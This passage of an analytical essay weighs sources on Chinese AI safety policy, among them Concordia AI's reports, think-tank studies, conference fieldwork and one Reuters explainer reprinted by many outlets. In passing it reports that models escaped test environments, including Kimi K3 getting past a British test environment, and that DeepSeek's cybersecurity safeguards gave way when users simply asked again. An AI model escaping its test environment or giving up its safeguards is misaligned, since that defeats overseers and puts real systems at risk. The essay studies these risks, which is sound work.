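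Tse has publicly taken a side in the debate that his group's reports inform. In a Time op-ed, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, he rejected the argument that America needn't bother with safety because China doesn't. His case would be weaker if foreign readers concluded from the reports that Chinese institutions were doing little about safety, and so would the case for the international cooperation that Concordia AI promotes.

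Concordia AI also has ties to foreign institutions. Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian Tse* (2025) lists him as a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation founded in Oxford, and a former adviser to the Partnership on AI, an American non-profit. Kwan Yee Ng, who co-wrote the 2026 report, publishes research on China and manages Concordia AI's work with the United Nations and the global AI summits (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*). She contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and based her FAR.AI talk, *AI Policy in China*, on one of the State of AI Safety in China reports. Concordia AI could therefore be biased by its ties to foreign partners who want cooperation to succeed, as well as by pressure to please Beijing.

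Concordia AI describes itself as a "social enterprise", which usually means a business with a public purpose. The term doesn't show who its clients or donors are, or how much of its income depends on any one of them. A reader would need that information for each year it published a report to judge its financial independence.

Chinese law limits the funding available to independent groups. Foreign non-profits must register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public security authorities oversee the system. ChinaTalk cites research that found many Chinese non-profits received 80 to 90% of their money from abroad before the law on foreign organisations, and a similar share from inside China in the years after it. ChinaTalk describes independent Chinese safety organisations in general as thinly staffed or financially opaque.

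An organisation in Beijing also has to consider the laws on espionage and secrets, and could lose its access to officials or its place on a committee. Concordia AI therefore has good reasons to avoid some subjects and to choose its words carefully, though this doesn't show that anyone has told it what to write. Its access also produces information. The full text of Premier Li Qiang's speech at the 2025 World AI Conference was never published, but Concordia AI's staff attended and could report that he had discussed some subjects in more depth than the official summary suggested.

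Concordia AI does publish unflattering findings. It called the companies' accounts of how they carried out their safety commitments "relatively generic" and pointed out that the revised commitments don't define the frontier risks they mention. It noted that the 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law created no new obligations for AI developers. It also relayed CAICT's poor results for Chinese coding models.

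Sceptics can use Concordia AI's work too. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Chinese regulators often serve political or industry interests, and cites the 2025 report's account of enforcement as evidence.

These examples make it unlikely that Concordia AI simply produces favourable publicity, but they are less reassuring about what it leaves out. Here it criticises companies, missing details and weak provisions, but it doesn't accuse any senior official of acting in bad faith. Readers can use the links to check its entries, but not to find out which documents it saw and decided not to cover.

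The reports are therefore most reliable on what a particular document contains and when it came out, and less reliable as a sample of everything that happened. A reader trying to judge a document's significance should also look for an assessment by someone who did not help write it.

### Newer monitors

Several other newsletters now cover some of the same topics. The China AI Bulletin comes out every two weeks and draws on government filings, standards, model releases and industry news (Safe AI Forum's *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*). It covers new models, export controls and economic policy as well as safety research and governance, so its readers are more likely to see safety measures alongside other Chinese AI policy. The Safe AI Forum, the American non-profit that runs it, promotes international cooperation on extreme AI risks. Unlike Concordia AI, the forum doesn't depend on access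 in Beijing, but it has a similar interest in showing that cooperation is possible.

Colville started AI Under Heaven at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute in July 2026. *AI Under Heaven—01* came out just after that year's World AI Conference. It examined what Xi meant when he endorsed open-source AI, and reported a British finding that users could get past DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards just by asking again.

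These newsletters often draw on the same Chinese documents, so when they agree about what a document contains, this mainly confirms that their reading of it is correct. Comparing their choice of subjects can be more informative. If two of them covered a safety failure at a Chinese company and Concordia AI didn't, a single omission could easily be due to chance or a lack of staff time, but a pattern of omissions over a year would be evidence of a bias that readers couldn't detect by checking Concordia AI's links.

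## Think-tank analysis, interviews and repeated sources

In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment published a detailed study by three researchers of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. After dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese documents, the researchers still could not say which ministry supported it or what it would eventually do. A newsletter can be useful just by reporting what a document contains. Think tanks also try to explain why an institution acted and what it will do next, which requires more inference and usually some conversations with the people involved.

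### Carnegie's study of CnAISDA

Singer and colleagues had little public information about CnAISDA. It debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris, where it shared a document with six proposals for international cooperation. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who leads a research centre at Tsinghua University, wrote in an English-language op-ed about the launch that CnAISDA had government support.

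| Question | Carnegie's answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What does CnAISDA do? | Mainly represents China abroad | Launch in Paris, English-only website, no sign of its own testing |
| Who is at its centre? | Tsinghua University | Phone number, address and listed experts |
| How did it come about? | Several groups competed for the role in 2024 | New institutes and websites, and probably interviews |
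| Which ministry backs it? | Not established, possibly the state planner | The planner's growing role in AI policy |
| Does it have staff or a budget? | Apparently not | Nothing on the public record |

The study rarely shows which claims came from interviews. For the second half of 2024, its footnotes cover public events such as a Party meeting and a speech at the United Nations. The sentences about rumours, rival bids and debates over who would lead the new body have no footnotes, so they probably came from interviews. The acknowledgements thank six people for comments but name no interviewees. This protects the people interviewed, but readers can't tell whether they were mostly CnAISDA's founders or also included groups that lost out. Founders would have the most to tell, and the study portrays them favourably, as far-sighted experts who persuaded a government. Public evidence supports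 part of this account, because the scientist Zeng Yi showed a slide with the network's name at the United Nations five months before the launch.

The paper's conclusion that CnAISDA's work is mainly international follows closely from the evidence. Its inference that the government backed CnAISDA mostly to gain a part in global discussions is weaker. TC260 had already published a domestic safety framework by then, so officials may have given CnAISDA the foreign work because other bodies were handling the domestic work.

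The study also cautiously suggests that CnAISDA's experts may be influencing China's leaders, citing Xi's remarks on AI risk in April 2025. Those remarks came after CnAISDA's launch, but the Party leadership had called for an AI safety oversight system in July 2024, seven months before the launch, and Xi could have been following that decision.

Unusually, they also named a test in advance, writing that the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July would show how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. According to Concordia AI, Premier Li Qiang opened the conference and CnAISDA hosted its first plenary on AI safety. The conference also produced an action plan with detailed safety proposals, but it was unclear how anyone would carry them out, and there was little sign of firm commitments.

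In June, Elmgren, Singer and Guest left open whether CnAISDA could change domestic policy. Their October update, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), says that the conference drew more foreign visitors than before and let CnAISDA meet counterparts from abroad, but that CnAISDA "faces obstacles to turning ambition into influence". The summer's events mostly confirmed its role abroad.

Geopolitechs predicted in September 2025 that a new world AI organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of such an organisation, WAICO. But its announced work is mostly training and infrastructure for developing countries, so it is not clear that it has taken over CnAISDA's role.

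### Fieldwork at the 2026 World AI Conference

Three contributors to the Asia Society's report went to the 2026 conference in Shanghai, and two of them formed apparently opposite impressions of AI safety. Alvin Wang Graylin wrote that laboratories treated safety as a compliance duty and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Paul Triolo saw a "major evolution in thinking" since the year before and called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking.

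Graylin drew on laboratory leaders and on contacts close to the regulators, who told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Triolo concentrated on safety specialists, including Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, who presented a system for testing models and agents throughout their development. Graylin noted that some safety institutions were paying more attention to loss of control. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory could demand access to a company's model before release. The two accounts are compatible if China's safety institutions are growing but have little power over developers.

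Neither author says how many people he spoke to. Graylin even ranks what his Chinese contacts wanted from Washington by "frequency and intensity", without giving any numbers. A number alone wouldn't settle the matter, because people who work together or follow the same official line tend to give similar answers. Suppose a visitor asks *n* people to rate how seriously laboratories take loss of control, and any two answers have a correlation of *ρ*. The interviews are then worth only about this many independent ones:

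n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 30 interviews and a hypothetical correlation of 0.2, the result is 4.4. The visitor can't raise it above 1/ρ, or 5, by interviewing more people from the same circle, so interviewing one person outside that circle could be more useful than interviewing ten more inside it.

Interviewees may also want something from the visitor. Several told Graylin that laboratories short of computing power were more likely to cut corners, and that Washington would let them have more if it really cared about safety. The admission about cutting corners is fairly credible because it is unflattering, but blaming a shortage of computing power is less credible because Chinese companies would benefit if American officials believed it.

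Laboratory leaders also told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to close their models. He noted that this conflicted with press reports of planned export controls and offered three possible explanations: the leaders did not know about the plans, officials were still arguing, or the controls would be narrower than a general move away from open models. The October draft best fits the third explanation, because it allowed automatic licences for open-sourcing. But the commerce ministry had already consulted at least three companies by then, so some leaders may have known about the talks and decided not to discuss them with a foreigner.

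Some fieldwork reaches readers second-hand. In his Lawfare article, Uren quotes two journalists, Lily Ottinger and Kai Williams, who toured Chinese AI laboratories in May 2026. They reported that almost every researcher they met complained about a shortage of computing power. Uren took this as evidence that American chip controls work and argued that Washington should reinforce them, while Graylin's contacts cited the same shortage in arguing for relaxing them.

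The passage Uren quotes contains nothing about safety. He also writes that Chinese AI regulation focuses on censorship and that regulators will eventually restrict very capable models, but he doesn't attribute either claim to the visit. Both claims may be right, but citing the article as first-hand evidence of how Chinese laboratories handle safety would give it too much weight.

### Who talks to foreigners

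English-speaking audiences hear repeatedly from some of the same people. Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI appeared on the podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* in May 2024, produced by the Carnegie Council (which is separate from the Carnegie Endowment). Ng gave the talk *AI Policy in China* that October, and Tse later appeared on The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. Someone who followed all three would have heard from only one organisation in China, through three foreign outlets. When The Cognitive Revolution's host went to China in 2026, he also took his figures for Chinese safety papers from Concordia AI's database.

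Tsinghua University is the other common point of contact. Xue Lan leads its institute on international AI governance and is dean of a master's programme in which about 80% of students come from outside China. Fu Ying's centre has held long-running talks with American think tanks. These scholars are well informed, and some advise the government, but foreigners can easily mistake the views of one university for those of China's experts in general.

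Serving officials at the CAC are much harder to interview. Graylin's best information on regulation came from people close to the regulators, who may have known the official view without being able to explain how officials reached it. Foreign readers mostly hear from officials through speeches and articles. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned in September 2026 about models that break out of test environments and attack real systems, but a prepared warning gives outsiders no chance to ask which Chinese models the CAC had tested.

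Visitors can meet company researchers, as Ottinger and Williams did, but engineers who work on unreleased models have good reasons to say little, including China's secrecy laws. So those best able to explain whether a test ever delayed a release are among the least likely to do so.

People who choose to discuss AI safety with foreigners probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Outsiders can check whether these people are only saying what visitors want to hear by looking at what they do at home. Xue chaired the advisory body behind the 2021 ethical norms, which called for AI to remain under human control. Andrew Yao, a prize-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua, told the 2024 Shanghai conference that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". So the two men aren't voicing concern only to please foreigners, though this doesn't show how many of their colleagues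 share it.

### What closed dialogues can disclose

Some of these scholars also meet foreign experts in private. Many such meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else was there. A participant can report that a Chinese expert worried about loss of control, but readers can't find out whether the expert advises a minister or had only read the same foreign papers as everyone else.

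Joint statements are easier to assess because people sign them. Yao is a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose Chinese and Western participants have published several warnings about existential risk. Xue signed two of the first three statements. A signature is good evidence that someone would publicly accept the wording, but the final text doesn't show who wanted it stronger or weaker, or what participants dropped because they couldn't agree.

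Participants sometimes describe the general mood of a meeting. Before the September 2026 summit between Xi and Trump, Chinese think tanks and technology companies held informal talks with American counterparts. Al Bayan's *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026), an Arabic version of a Financial Times report, relays unnamed participants' accounts that both sides worried about very powerful systems escaping control, but that competition made it harder to agree on rules.

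Xiao Qian, whose Tsinghua institute took part in the talks, spoke under her own name. She said Chinese safety experts were disappointed by an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development while preserving America's lead. Because the essay was public, she could criticise it without revealing anything from the talks. Her comments are good evidence of how she and probably some colleagues saw the essay, but they add little to what outsiders know about the meetings.

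The shared worry about loss of control is also limited evidence of wider concern, because experts who spend their time on such talks are likely to have that worry already. The Chinese participants could not commit their government to anything. The two leaders had reportedly agreed in May to start an official AI dialogue, but no formal talks had taken place by mid-September. The informal meetings gave outsiders some idea of what experts might recommend, but not of whether officials would agree.

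### Three readings of overlapping evidence

Carnegie, China Media Project and CNAS, the Washington think tank that called for action against Chinese AI developers, have drawn quite different conclusions from much of the same evidence. The Carnegie column in the table describes the CnAISDA study.

| | Carnegie, June 2025 | China Media Project, July 2025 | CNAS, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis | Experts worried about catastrophic risk are gaining influence, though growth comes first | Western researchers see a convergence that is partly imagined | Chinese AI governance is an instrument of political control |
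| Main sources | Interviews and Chinese documents | The December 2024 commitments, a safety standard, sample test questions and chatbot replies | Chinese laws, American model tests, interviews, a roundtable and other analysts' work |
| Where it parts from the others | Treats frontier risk as a concern added to content control | Reads "safety" in the commitments through the standard | Infers the purpose of the rules from the nature of the party-state |
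| Main audience | Governments and institutes that might work with China | Western AI researchers and developers | The US government and its allies |
| Funder named | None in the acknowledgements | None in the article | Coefficient Giving |

Carnegie and China Media Project disagree most directly about the safety commitments that Chinese companies signed in December 2024. China Media Project looked at sample test questions that a key body in drafting the standard had helped to write. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and some academic research and public art as possible extremism. They are strong evidence of what companies have to test for, but they don't contradict Singer and colleagues, who also write that China's 2023 rules on generative AI focused mainly on politically sensitive content.

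The two sources disagree over whether the companies' commitments were about anything more. Singer and colleagues see them as a Chinese version of the pledges that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which one Chinese company, Z.AI, signed at the time. China Media Project interprets them in terms of the standard. The expanded commitments of July 2025 give Singer and colleagues' reading some support because they mention frontier risks, but they don't define those risks, so they are weak evidence that the companies had started testing for them.

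Remler (2026), in his CNAS report *Red Lines*, goes further than China Media Project, writing that China's AI governance framework "is not about safety in the Western sense" and exists to keep AI under the Party's authority. One of his examples is the 2025 version of TC260's framework, which lists "challenges to existing social order" and "supply chain safety" among its risks. He cites both the Chinese text and Sheehan and Singer's analysis of it, but in that passage he leaves out the 2025 version's new principle on preventing loss of control, which fits his thesis less well.

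Remler's argument is strongest when he describes particular legal duties. Chinese rules do require AI to reflect socialist values, and readers can check the text. His general thesis is harder to test. If Beijing made companies test whether their models could help someone build biological weapons, the state would gain more oversight of AI, which he could count as further political control. The testing would also make the models safer, so evidence that a rule increases the Party's power doesn't show that the rule has no safety purpose.

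The three accounts also come from different organisations but aren't entirely separate. Remler cites Carnegie, Geopolitechs, ChinaTalk and Lingua Sinica, China Media Project's newsletter. Alex Colville wrote China Media Project's critique before he started his newsletter at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, so sceptical articles from the two organisations may be by the same person. China Media Project pointed out that two scientists who contributed to the standard had written a paper with Singer and Sheehan. Such contacts probably improve analysts' access, but could also make them more sympathetic.

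Earlier careers can also influence analysts, though they are not evidence that a conclusion is wrong. Remler led AI policy in a State Department technology office, and Elmgren has worked with CSET and OpenAI (AI Frontiers' *Karson Elmgren*).

CNAS names Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as the funder of its report. It says it keeps sole editorial control and publishes a list of its donors every year. It would be unfair to trust its report less than the other two just because CNAS named a funder. Readers would need the same information about Carnegie and China Media Project to compare the three.

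### One Reuters report in eight outlets

In September 2026 Reuters published an explainer on how China was preparing for AI that escapes human control. At least eight outlets carried or rewrote it, including The Straits Times, CNA, The Standard, Outlook India and, under the same headline, New Zealand's Otago Daily Times. Someone who found several of these articles might think different reporters had confirmed the same facts. This is circular sourcing, in which reports seem to support one another but rest on one original source.

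The articles differ partly because Reuters seems to have updated its report. The Straits Times ran a version with Xi's speech, while The Standard ran what appears to be a later one without it. Tracing the main claims about China's preparations back to their origins gives this result:

| Claim | Origin | Straits Times | CNA | The Standard | Outlook India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 and 2025 frameworks warn of loss of control | TC260, guided by the CAC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
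| A new principle guards against threats to human survival | Expert commentary on the CAC's website | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guidelines on agents mention "operational loss of control" | CAC and two other agencies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI should always remain under human control | Xi's speech | Yes | No | No | No |
| Models that escape test environments need particular vigilance | Wang Lihong of the CAC | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
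| Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks | Brian Tse | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A mandatory standard for agents would be a world first | Brian Tse | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These seven claims come mainly from three sources: the CAC and bodies working with it, Xi, and Tse. The Straits Times article includes claims from the CAC and Xi, while the other three articles include claims from the CAC and Tse.

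Even a count of three overstates the number of independent sources. The CAC is a Party body and Xi leads the Party, so their agreement shows a consistent official line rather than two independent judgments. Tse is outside the government, but Concordia AI belongs to a TC260 working group on AI safety. The explainer also uses evidence from Hugging Face and British researchers, but that evidence concerns how models behave, not what Chinese officials are doing about them.

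How much this matters depends on the claim. One reliable copy of the framework is enough to show that it mentions loss of control, and newspaper articles repeating the point would add nothing. It is harder to establish whether officials treat the risk as a priority, because the explainer has no source on this that is clearly independent of the institutions it describes.

Treating copies as separate confirmations can make a reader far too confident. Suppose a claim is three times as likely to appear in a Reuters report if it is true as if it is false, and a reader starts at even odds. After one report, the odds that the claim is true are 3 to 1, or 75%. Seeing eight copies of that report should leave the reader at 75%, but counting them as eight independent reports would mean multiplying by three eight times, giving odds of 6,561 to 1, or more than 99.9%.

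Rewriting can also introduce errors. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) attributes the emphasis on "trusted application" to the 2024 framework, but TC260 added that principle in 2025. Enikos' *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη εκτός ελέγχου* (2026), from a Greek news site, places an incident with Moonshot's Kimi K3 in China, but the model had got past a British test environment. It also changes the framework's sudden "leap" in AI's intelligence to an "explosion". This sounds like a reference to the "intelligence explosion", the theory that AI could rapidly improve itself. Reuters had not mentioned that theory.

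Other changes are subtler. Reuters reported that warnings from Anthropic's researchers had drawn attention in China, but HuffPost Greece wrote that the warnings had drawn the attention of China's leadership. Outlook India attributes only two statements directly to Reuters, so readers could mistake the rest for Outlook India's own reporting. CNA added new sources, including editorials from two Chinese state newspapers and a Foreign Ministry comment. These mainly respond to American calls for a slowdown, so they don't confirm the claims about China's safety rules.

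Tse's comment that Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks appeared in at least four of the eight outlets. In the same month, Chan (2026) argued in the New York Times essay *China is scared of AI* that people in China generally worry less about AI as an existential threat. The two claims are compatible, because Tse was talking about experts and Chan mostly about political leaders and company founders. But counting articles would make Tse's claim look better supported, only because more of the outlets had reprinted the same quotation.
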